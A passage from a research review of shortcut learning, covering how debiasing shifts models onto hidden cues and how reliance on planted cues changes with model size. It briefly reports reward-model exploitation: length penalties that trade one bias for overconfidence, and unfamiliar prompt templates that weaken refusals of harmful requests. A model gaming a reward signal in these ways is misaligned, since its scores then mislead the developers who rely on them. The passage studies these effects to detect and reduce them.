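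In preference data, the source of an output can strongly predict whether people prefer it. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks in which people choose the better of two AI-generated videos. On one benchmark, knowing only which systems made the two videos was enough to predict 74.1% of the human choices. This correlation is partly legitimate, because better systems make better videos, but a reward model could learn to recognise the system instead of judging the video. For text, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models gave somewhat higher scores to outputs from the language model they were built on than other reward models did. This shows that the source, or something correlated with it, affects the scores, but not that it makes them less accurate.

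The clearest evidence that a model can benefit from the style of model-written text comes from Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*. They studied MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which a model has to find a rewritten version of a maths problem among 117,088 documents. A language model wrote all the correct documents. The researchers trained copies of one small model on 6,145 examples each, all based on the same source problems, and measured how often the correct document came first on the easiest part of the benchmark:

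| Origin of the matching pairs in the training data | Correct document ranked first |
|---|---|
| No further training | 8.3% |
| Edits that a computer algebra program checked | 17.1% |
| Rewrites by a language model with an unrelated prompt | 46.9% |
| Rewrites by a language model with the benchmark's own prompt | 62.4% |

The last model led the second by 45 points, although different language models wrote its training data and the benchmark. An unrelated prompt still produced 30 of those points, and a second unrelated prompt produced 22. When the researchers instead translated the problems into another language and back, the gain was less than two points. Translation changes a text less than a free rewrite does, so some of the advantage may come from practice with heavier rewording rather than from style.

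The researchers then tested the models on olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages. The lead shrank from 45 points to 10, and both models did worse than the model with no further training, which found 84.7% of the matches. Problems reprinted in the same language showed no measurable lead. Most of the advantage on the benchmark therefore did not carry over to duplicates that people had written. Habibullah and colleagues point out that removing easy examples cannot fix this, because the whole benchmark shares the same style.

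Such a test requires a second dataset with the same task but a different source, which researchers often lack. They can also have someone rewrite the test examples in another style and check that the labels stay the same, or plant an artificial author's style in the training data. Rewriting is a less certain test, since Mansour and Heckel's classifier still recognised the source of many rewritten texts. If a model's predictions did not change after rewriting, the model might be ignoring the source or still recognising it.

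The evidence on human writers is also of little use for judging the effect of model size. Geva and colleagues tested only the base version of BERT, which struggled to recognise MNLI's writers. Repeating their experiments with larger models would show whether these recognise writers better, and whether the gap between accuracy on familiar writers and accuracy on new ones then widens. Under the substitution hypothesis, that gap should grow even as scores on HANS improve.

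## Experiments in which removing one bias increases reliance on another

Researchers can test for substitution by planting two cues in the training data and debiasing a model against only one. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) did this with BERT in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, and their results are the most direct evidence that substitution can happen in language models.

### Two planted cues

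The researchers built six tasks, three with lists of ten numbers and three with English sentences. Each example is a pair of lists or sentences, and the model chooses between two labels. The targeted cue is a single word or number associated with one label. The hidden cue depends on whether part of one list or sentence matches the other.

| Task | What determines the label | Targeted cue | Hidden cue |
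|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | Which list has the larger first number | A 1 or a 2 in one of the lists | The last or the second-to-last numbers match |
| Number addition | Which list's first five numbers have the larger sum | Same | Same |
| Factorisation | Whether the first five numbers of either list add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13 | Same | Same |
| Lexical inference | Whether two words are synonyms or antonyms | "Like" or "love" in place of "hate" | Both sentences open with "What we think" or "What we believe", or each has a different one |
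| Logical inference | Whether a list of names makes an and/or statement true | "Running" or "cycling" in place of "walking" | The endings "once more" and "once again" match or differ |
| Commonsense inference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "Inside" or "within" in place of "in" | The openings "being told" and "being narrated" match or differ |

Each cue has a version for each label, and some examples contain neither cue, so the absence of a cue doesn't reveal the answer. The researchers then debiased BERT against the targeted cue with reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularisation. They gave these methods the exact list of examples that contained the targeted cue, but no information about the hidden one.

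Reliance on a cue was measured as how often the model's prediction matches the label the cue points to, while the correct answer and the other cue vary independently. A score of 0.5 means the model ignores the cue, and a score of 1 means the model always follows it.

After ordinary training, BERT's agreement with the targeted cue was between 0.85 and 0.99. Reweighting and the product of experts brought it down to between 0.47 and 0.50 in every task. Agreement with the hidden cue mostly went the other way:

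| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy without either cue, ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 95% → 86–94% |
| Number addition | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 83% → 77–81% |
| Factorisation | 0.69 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 50% → 50% |
| Lexical inference | 0.75 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 68% → 67–70% |
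| Logical inference | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 100% → 94–99.7% |
| Commonsense inference | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 50% → 50–51% |

In lexical inference, reweighting and the product of experts made BERT follow the hidden cue almost always. Its accuracy on examples without cues barely changed, so it had stopped using one shortcut without getting better at recognising synonyms. The paper describes the rise in reliance on the hidden cue as consistent, but confidence regularisation slightly lowered that reliance in three of the six tasks, and in number addition only reweighting raised it by much.

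Task difficulty explains part of the pattern. BERT could not learn factorisation or commonsense inference at all, and on both tasks it came to rely almost completely on the hidden cue after reweighting or a product of experts. But BERT solved logical inference perfectly when neither cue was present, and after reweighting its predictions still agreed with the hidden cue 90% of the time.

The researchers also repeated the experiment without the hidden cue, so that BERT had no other planted shortcut to use. Reweighting raised accuracy on the greater-number task from 87% to 96%. All three methods lowered accuracy on lexical inference, from 72% to between 66% and 71%, and accuracy on factorisation and commonsense inference stayed close to chance. Removing a shortcut therefore helped BERT learn the easiest of the number tasks, but helped little or not at all on harder tasks.

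### Why reliance shifts

Suppose that half of 100 training examples contain the targeted cue and half contain the hidden one, independently of each other. Then 25 examples contain both cues, 25 only the targeted cue, 25 only the hidden cue and 25 neither. In ordinary training, once a model learns the targeted cue, it quickly gets the 50 examples that contain it right, and these then contribute almost nothing to further learning.

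Reweighting removes most of the weight from the 50 examples with the targeted cue. Ravichander and colleagues rescale the weights in each batch to sum to one, so the other 50 examples now count about twice as much. Half of these contain the hidden cue. The model can lower its loss on them by learning what the words mean or, more easily, by checking whether two phrases match. The loss does not favour the intended task over the next easiest predictor.

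A model that has switched to another cue will still pass a test for the targeted one. In lexical inference, the ordinary model's agreement with the targeted cue was 0.90, which implies that it was right at most about 20% of the time when that cue pointed to the wrong label. After reweighting, the cue hardly mattered, so accuracy on such examples should be near the 67% that BERT scored without cues. If the test examples also contain the hidden cue, and it still points to the right label as it did in training, accuracy will be close to 100%. A model that relies more on the hidden cue therefore does better on this test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, makes the same criticism of how researchers evaluate debiasing in general, since such tests show only that a model avoids particular known shortcuts.

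Reweighting, the product of experts and filtering all led to more reliance on the hidden cue as the researchers corrupted a larger share of the lexical inference labels. Filtering, which discards every example that contains the targeted cue, led to the most reliance.

### The Whac-A-Mole effect in images

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. In their UrbanCars dataset, the model classifies cars as urban types, such as sedans, or country types, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a fire plug or a cow, each match the car's type in 95% of the training images.

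With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.6% on images like those in the training set. It fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were. The researchers then applied four debiasing methods that use labels for the cue they target, but supplied labels for only one of the two cues. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of these methods.

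| Training | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, selected with background labels | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Balanced subsampling, background labels | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary, selected with object labels | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Balanced subsampling, object labels | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |

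Across all four methods, the drop for the unlabelled cue grew to 1.2–3.9 times its original size. Methods that infer the biased examples from a partly trained model had the same problem, because the model learns the two cues at different times. It mainly predicted the background after one pass through the data, then relied less on the background and more on the object after two. When its detector had trained for one pass, the method Just Train Twice therefore reduced the background drop to 8.1 points but raised the object drop to 13.3. With a detector trained for two passes, the background drop rose to 23.3 and the object drop fell to 5.3. A developer who knew about only one of the cues could have mistaken one of these results for a success.

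More pretraining can also have mixed effects. Li and colleagues compared an image model trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with one of the same design pretrained on 3.6 billion images. When they trained only a final layer on top of the pretrained model, it lost 20 points on drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, compared with 50 for the ImageNet-only model. But it lost 10.4 points when backgrounds changed, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only model. When they fine-tuned the whole pretrained model instead, it lost only 4.4 points on changed backgrounds, so the pretraining data alone did not cause the increase.

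### More weight or less opposition

On images where both cues mislead, the drop in accuracy shrank in every case. One might expect it to stay the same if the classifiers had simply exchanged one shortcut for another, so this result points to a second explanation. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows mathematically how accuracy can get worse for one cue even when the model gives that cue no more weight than before.

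Suppose a classifier adds up 2 points for the car, 1 for the background and 2.5 for the object, with a misleading cue's points counted as negative, and is right when the total is above zero. If only the object is misleading, the total is 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. Once debiasing removes the background, the total is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the classifier is wrong, even though the object still counts for 2.5 points. If both cues are misleading, removing the background improves the total from −1.5 to −0.5, but the classifier is still wrong.

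In Alavi's simplified linear model, removing cues never lowers accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, although it can lower accuracy on others. A test with bird photographs showed the same pattern. Training against the background cue raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only a watermark was misleading.

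The losses can be much larger when there are more cues. Alavi planted eight cues in pictures of cats and dogs and trained against four of them. Accuracy then fell by 42 points on images where the only misleading cues were from the other four. The cues were also hard to detect one at a time, because when one changed, the others could keep the prediction the same. Changing one cue and counting flipped predictions revealed none of the cues in three of five runs, but measuring how far the model's scores moved revealed all eight.

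The same effect could explain some of the results for BERT. Suppose half of the test examples contain the targeted cue, and an ordinary model follows that cue whenever it is present and the hidden cue otherwise. The model's agreement with the hidden cue would be 0.5 on examples with the targeted cue and 1 on the rest. The average would be 0.75, the value Ravichander and colleagues measured in lexical inference. If the model then ignored the targeted cue, its agreement would rise to 1 even if it had learned nothing new about the hidden cue.

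This cannot explain the rise in number addition. Under the same assumption, the original score of 0.61 means that BERT followed the hidden cue about 71% of the time when the targeted cue was absent. Ignoring the targeted cue would therefore raise the score to 0.71, but reweighting raised it to 0.90, so BERT must have learned to use the hidden cue more. Measuring agreement with the hidden cue before and after debiasing, only on examples without the targeted cue, would distinguish the two explanations. The distinction may matter little to users, since in both cases the model fails more often when the hidden cue is misleading.

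### What debiased models still encode

Debiasing can also leave the targeted cue in a model's internal representation, as Joshi and colleagues found for word overlap and negation. An earlier paper, *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021), used the same compression measure on BERT and compared the results with the models' robustness. Higher compression again means the cue is easier to recover.

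For word overlap in MNLI, compression was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. Yet debiasing raised accuracy on the matching non-entailed pairs in HANS from 39% to between 53% and 75%. Strengthening one of the debiasing methods made overlap even easier to recover. Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, although each correlation is based on only six to eight models. In SNLI, two debiased models did better on HANS than the ordinary model but encoded overlap less strongly, so accuracy on HANS can improve without an increase in compression.

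The increase shows that better scores on a challenge set are not evidence that a model no longer represents the old cue. It doesn't show that BERT still used the shortcut or moved to another cue, because a model may need to represent overlap to handle it correctly. For this reason, Ravichander and colleagues measured predictions instead.

### Replications in large language models

The closest recent counterpart comes from training chat models, where developers penalise length because reward models often score long answers higher. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, with and without such a penalty. As they increased the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions fell from 56%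 to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

The researchers interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler explanation is that short answers leave less room for reasoning and expressions of doubt, so the length penalty itself pushed the model towards confident answers. Their measure of sycophancy, another bias they tracked, did not change significantly.

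They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a mitigation that removed a bias from one that replaced it with another or overcorrected, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer, because the outcome depends on the model that developers then train with the corrected reward. Telling these cases apart requires examining that model's own answers and tracking other features in them. This requires a list of features, so it would still miss a shift to a cue that nobody has thought of. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they reviewed reported enough to rule out that one bias had replaced another.

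Other results are more mixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that efforts to reduce length bias can make reward models prefer short wrong answers to correct ones, which overcorrects for length rather than shifting reliance to a new cue. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), training language models against gender bias improved overall fairness scores but increased bias about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability when the context was ambiguous. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found that reducing one social bias sometimes increased others and sometimes reduced them. The last two papers study biases about groups of people, which may be related to each other in ways that other dataset cues are not.

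### From debiasing to larger models

None of this work repeats the experiment with two planted cues on large chat models. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the three language tasks on DeBERTa-large, a newer model than BERT, and found largely similar behaviour. Their tasks are artificial, with at most two planted cues, and the hidden cue is a simple match between phrases. The alternative cues in a real dataset may all be weak or complicated, and might be harder for a model to learn than the task itself.

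The bigger difficulty for the substitution hypothesis is that these experiments used debiasing to discourage reliance on known biases. In ordinary training, using negation and word overlap still lowers a larger model's loss, so there is no comparable pressure to replace them. A larger model might rely on them less because it learns more from the exceptions, as Tu and colleagues found for pretrained models, but if it handles the exceptions by understanding them, it does not need another shortcut. Size alone would cause substitution only if some hidden cues were easier to learn, or more useful, for larger models than for smaller ones.

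## Experiments with planted cues in models of different sizes

Researchers can test how size affects reliance on cues by planting a cue in a training set and training models of different sizes on that data. They choose how strongly the cue predicts the label, then compare each model's scores on a test set where the cue points to the right label, as in training, and another where it points to the wrong one. Unlike in the debiasing experiments, the training does not discourage models from using any cue.

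### Why the test should reverse the cue

Suppose two models each follow a planted cue in 30% of examples and judge the rest from the text. The smaller one judges 70% of texts correctly, and the larger one 90%.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| No cue in the test set | 70% | 90% |
| Cue points to the right label | 79% | 93% |
| Cue points to the wrong label | 49% | 63% |
| Right minus wrong | 30 points | 30 points |
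| Right minus no cue | 9 points | 3 points |

Reversing the cue shows that both models rely on it equally. Comparing the cued test set with one without it makes the larger model look three times as robust, because that model makes fewer errors that the cue could correct.

The reversed test can also make a larger model seem less reliant on the cue than it is. Real models may follow a cue mainly when the text leaves their predictions uncertain. A model whose predictions are seldom uncertain will then lose little accuracy, even if it gives the cue as much weight as a smaller model does.

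### Words, styles and concepts in BERT and Llama

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven types of cue and compared BERT, with 110 million parameters, to three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion. The tasks were to predict the star rating of Yelp reviews, the emotion in short online comments, and a beer's rating for "palate", which is how it feels in the mouth. The cues fall into three groups:

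- **Words.** The researchers inserted "honestly", or one of 15 phrases with that meaning, or an opening sentence that named a country or a city as the place of writing. The places in the test set did not occur in training, so a model had to recognise the category.
- **Style.** Llama 2 70B rewrote the texts in formal or casual language, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway.
- **Concepts.** The researchers joined each palate review to a review of another aspect of beer. In one version, the palate rating was linked to whether the added text discussed aroma or appearance. In the other, the added review gave the aroma the same rating as the palate.

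At full strength, "honestly" appeared in every five-star Yelp review, 75% of four-star reviews, and so on down to none of the one-star reviews. The reversed test set flipped this order. A model that predicted five stars whenever "honestly" appeared and one star otherwise would score 40% on the ordinary test set and 0% on the reversed one.

The table shows how far each model's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the individual labels, fell when the cue was reversed.

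| Planted cue | Dataset | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | Yelp | 0.310 | 0.042 | 0.562 | 0.099 |
| "Honestly" | Emotions | 0.481 | 0.320 | 0.110 | 0.229 |
| Phrases like "honestly" | Yelp | 0.203 | 0.059 | 0.142 | 0.010 |
| Phrases like "honestly" | Emotions | 0.337 | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.191 |
| Country or city | Yelp | 0.334 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
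| Country or city | Emotions | 0.427 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Formal or casual | Yelp | 0.215 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.251 |
| Formal or casual | Emotions | 0.491 | 0.359 | 0.367 | 0.315 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | Yelp | 0.334 | 0.054 | 0.134 | 0.084 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | Emotions | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.340 | 0.367 |
| Aroma or appearance discussed | Beer | 0.128 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
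| Rating of the aroma | Beer | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.226 |

The Llama models lost less than BERT in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions involve Llama 3 8B and the less obvious cues, formality on Yelp and the aroma rating. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better pretraining may help a model capture subtle features and so make it more susceptible to subtle shortcuts, which would be a form of substitution.

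The results support no more than a conjecture. Llama 3 8B is barely larger than Llama 2 7B, and the two differ in pretraining data and design. The pattern also changes with the dataset. Of the four models, Llama 3 8B lost the most from the formality cue on Yelp and the least from it in the emotion data. Telling countries from cities requires some knowledge of the world, which larger models have more of, yet all three Llama models barely used that cue while BERT relied on it heavily.

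The two Llama 2 models offer the cleanest comparison of sizes. The larger one did worse in most settings, including all five on Yelp, but its scores were erratic. With "honestly" planted in the Yelp reviews, its macro-F1 fell from 0.723 to 0.161, and even this drop was not statistically significant.

Other scores suggest a measurement problem. Llama 2 7B classified 71.9% of the Yelp reviews correctly when "honestly" pointed to the correct rating, but its macro-F1 was only 0.514. All five ratings were equally common in the test set, so the two figures should be close. The model may sometimes have answered with something other than a rating from 1 to 5. Standard software counts each distinct invalid answer as an extra label with an F1 of zero, and two extra labels would lower an average of 0.72 to 0.51. If so, some of the drops in the table reflect invalid answers instead of reliance on a cue.

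The researchers also trained BERT and the Llama models differently. They updated all of BERT's weights over 15 to 20 passes through the data, but trained only small additions to the Llama models over 4 to 10 passes. The Llama models received written instructions with each text as well. Results on the beer data suggest that the Llama training did not go well. When the aroma rating pointed to the correct label, BERT reached a macro-F1 of 0.905 and Llama 3 8B only 0.667.

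The researchers also weakened the cues by multiplying the probabilities for each label by 0.8 or 0.6. This adds exceptions, such as five-star reviews without "honestly", and it greatly reduced the models' reliance on the cues. With "honestly" as the cue in the emotion data, BERT's accuracy dropped by 71 points at full strength, 31 at 0.8 and 6 at 0.6. Llama 2 7B's accuracy dropped by 49, 35 and 11 points, so the larger model lost more than BERT once the cue was weaker. This would be consistent with larger models being better at picking up weak cues, but the pattern was clear for only this cue, and Llama's drop at the lowest strength had a standard deviation of about nine points between runs.

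### Sentence structure and topic in OLMo-2

Comparing models within one family avoids many of these problems. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the same 21,606 sentences. They used both the base models and the versions trained to follow instructions.

The planted cue was a link between sentence structure and topic. Each sentence stated a fact from Wikipedia, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work. Each type of fact had its own template, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. For countries, one version was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". The researchers kept the templates' wording vague so that it would not reveal the topic.

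They then asked the models to complete sentences that used either the template for the fact's topic or one from another topic. They repeated this after replacing words with antonyms, rephrasing the sentence with a different structure, or filling the template with random words. Each cell gives accuracy with the correct topic's template, followed by accuracy with another topic's.

| Model | Training wording | Antonyms | Rephrased | Random words |
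|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 0.91 → 0.35 | 0.91 → 0.38 | 0.47 → 0.42 | 0.14 → 0.18 |
| 7B base | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.91 → 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.28 |
| 13B base | 0.94 → 0.37 | 0.92 → 0.43 | 0.81 → 0.55 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| 1B instruction-tuned | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.22 → 0.27 |
| 13B instruction-tuned | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.84 → 0.50 | 0.13 → 0.24 |

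Model size made no consistent difference to the main result. When the wording matched the training data, the 7B models lost 41 to 45 points, while the 1B and 13B models lost 51 to 57. Shaib and colleagues conclude that neither size nor instruction tuning reduces reliance on the template. The gap for rephrased sentences grew with size, but the 1B models could not answer many of these even with the right template, so their scores had less room to fall.

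The models cannot have relied on grammatical structure alone, because substituting random words with the same parts of speech reduced accuracy to below 0.3. Substituting antonyms did little harm to accuracy, so something about the wording must have mattered too.

Whether this cue is a shortcut is also debatable. Because the wording was vague, only the template and the subject indicated which fact should complete the sentence. When one model saw the French department of Tarn-et-Garonne in a template meant for stating what kind of thing the subject is, it answered "river" instead of "France". That is false, since the Tarn and the Garonne are rivers but the department is not, yet it is the right type of answer for the template. A model that has learned what each template is for will often lose points on this test.

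Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions with fixed templates. On a sentiment task with synonyms in the instructions, changing the template lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2 7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 both times. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. Their method also makes a gap between familiar and unfamiliar templates likely, because they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and a model that succeeds with one wording will probably succeed with a close synonym. In a separate case study, they found that unfamiliar templates could also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

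### Single planted tokens and adapter rank

In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) studied cues as small as one token. He fine-tuned models with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small adapter alongside them. The adapter's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change the model. Varying the rank therefore changes how much a model can learn in fine-tuning while its pretraining stays the same.

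One experiment added a date to the training film reviews with a particular label, and then to all 25,000 test reviews. The fine-tuned model labelled 98.7% of the test reviews negative when the dated training reviews were negative, and 98.0% positive when they were positive. A model trained without dates labelled 56% of the test reviews negative.

To study rank, Mateos Salles inserted cues into half of the training examples with one label. He then measured how much higher accuracy was on a test set with the same proportion of cues than on one without cues. For the smallest model, with 22 million parameters, this gap widened as rank increased when he inserted one token per example. When he inserted tokens equal to a tenth of each text's length, the gap narrowed from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64.

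His explanation is that an inserted token shifts a model's representation in roughly one direction, which even a rank-1 adapter can learn, while the task itself needs several directions. When the cue cannot explain all the data, a higher rank lets the adapter learn the task as well. This fits the result for heavy planting. For light planting, he argues that the cue alone can reduce the training loss enough that extra rank only makes the model rely on it more. This second argument is less convincing, because half of the examples with the label had no cue in either case.

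Under light planting, the effect of rank also depends on the token. In a model with 335 million parameters, the gap grew with rank for country names (from 0.7 to 3.0 points) and formatting tags (from 0.7 to 2.8), but shrank for dates (from 4.2 to 3.6). Under heavy planting, higher rank helps partly because the model learns faster. When the smallest model trained for 30,000 steps instead of 500, its gap at rank 1 fell from 20.1 to 5.3 points, close to the 4.3 points at rank 64.

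Under heavy planting, the gap on film reviews also shrank with model size:

| Model | Parameters | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.1 | 7.0 |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.5 | 1.7 |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 |

These figures do not show that the larger models ignored the cue, because it never appeared with the opposite label in the test set. The cue appeared in half the reviews with one label, and the two labels were equally common, so a quarter of the test reviews contained it. If a model would classify 96% of those correctly without the cue, the cue can raise its overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. A gap of 0.85 points would then mean that the cue eliminated most of the errors on those reviews.

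A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters is an exception to the trend, with a gap of 12.3 points. By the same arithmetic, it misclassified at least 49% of those reviews after the dates were removed. It had either come to depend on the dates or not learned the task.

### Cues in chat training and in prompts

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) included a much larger model in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents, with a planted pattern in either 10% or 90% of the data.

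The clearest effects came from a pattern in which the correct response to a question was always "no answer". Raising its share from 10% to 90% reduced accuracy as follows:

| Training method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | 44% → 12% | 48% → 13% | 47% → 7% |
| Learning from answers marked good or bad (KTO) | 28% → 22% | 30% → 7% | 34% → 31% |

The largest model lost the most accuracy with one method and the least with the other. In many of the other tasks, accuracy barely changed or even rose with more of the pattern. Shuieh and colleagues think larger models may be more robust overall but call the evidence inconclusive.

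Two papers found a clearer disadvantage for larger models when the cue was in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023), larger models were more likely to exploit cues planted in the prompt's worked examples, even when a cue appeared only once. In one task from *Inverse Scaling* (2023), models judged whether a bet was worth taking. In all the worked examples, good bets had won and bad bets had lost. Small models answered new questions almost at random, while larger ones learned the pattern and consistently judged bets by their outcome.

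Here the models did not update their weights, so the result reflects how well they infer a pattern from a few examples. A small model may avoid the shortcut only because it cannot find any pattern. Likewise, a small model could fail to pick up a subtle cue in its training data only because it cannot detect the cue.

### How predictive and how available a cue is

One explanation for these mixed results is that a model's choice of cue depends both on how often the cue indicates the right label and on how easily the model can extract it from the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these properties predictivity and availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

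Researchers used artificial data to test separately the effects of how well a shortcut feature predicts the label and how available it is to the network. Each example had a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so equally or less often. The researchers combined the two features into a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier, since some reliance is justified when both features carry information.

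When the features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available feature even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards it. Linear networks had relatively little bias, and the researchers prove that they have none in a simplified case.

For a wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer, they derive an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger value of

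a × μ,

where a is the feature's availability and μ is how far the feature's average for each label lies from zero, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The weaker feature therefore wins once it is about 1.24 times as available. For a feature that is right 55% of the time, the rule requires an advantage of about ten times, much like the earlier condition for which feature a network learns first.

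Hermann and colleagues tested small networks trained from scratch on artificial data, along with some image classifiers, but no language models. Their result on depth suggests that larger models should be more biased, but pretraining also changes how easily a model can extract each feature. A large language model can probably extract the sentiment of a review much more easily than BERT can, so an inserted word has less of an advantage. This would explain why the Llama models usually lost less than BERT.

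Pretraining may also make writing style easier to extract. A larger model will rely more on style if pretraining makes style easier to extract faster than it makes the task easier, as the substitution hypothesis predicts, and less if the task becomes easier faster. The effect of model size can therefore differ between cues and tasks, and to predict it researchers would have to measure how easily models can extract both the cue and the features the task requires.

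### Weak signals that only larger models keep

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason a larger model might use cues that a smaller one never learns. It covers rare tasks rather than dataset biases, and starts with a simple network that learns many tasks at once but can represent only a limited number of features.

A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's importance within that task. The researchers prove that the best network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features in each task have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore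 learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

During training, a small network repeatedly learns and forgets the rare feature. An example of the rare task moves the weights towards the feature, but the network is still learning the common tasks, and their updates soon pull the weights back. A larger network has already learned most of the features for the common tasks, so their updates become weak and the rare feature remains until the next rare example strengthens it.

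Huang and colleagues pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted short sequences from two invented tasks, one comparing tokens by a hidden order and one doing modular addition, at rates from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks when the sequences were rarer and could solve new instances, so they had not just memorised the examples.

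Two further results support the proposed mechanism. When the researchers inserted the same number of examples in larger but less frequent groups, the models learned less, which suggests that they forgot between groups. The researchers also measured how closely the updates from ordinary text aligned with the direction that helps the inserted task, where 0 means no alignment. In the neurons most involved in the comparison task, alignment averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and varied widely between batches, while it averaged nearly 0 in a model with a billion. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the task much less in the larger model.

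*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar pattern for other material planted in pretraining. In OLMo-2 models with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the effects of this material generally grew with model size, including the benefit of having seen test questions in advance.

Applying this to dataset biases requires an analogy between weak cues and rare features. The cue "to" in SNLI is common but only weakly correlated with the label. If a weak correlation lowers a feature's utility as rarity does, a small model would drop such cues and a larger one would keep them. This would support the hypothesis that larger models use more cues and give each one less weight.

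But examples that contradict a shortcut, such as the few MNLI pairs that break the word-overlap rule, are also rare. A model that retains rare signals better could therefore rely less on a strong known cue and be more sensitive to weak unknown ones. It could also be better at learning rare features of the task itself.

Cues may not compete for capacity during fine-tuning as they did in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch on a very broad mixture of text instead of a single task. Even BERT may have enough capacity to learn every useful cue in MNLI, in which case a larger model would gain little from having more.

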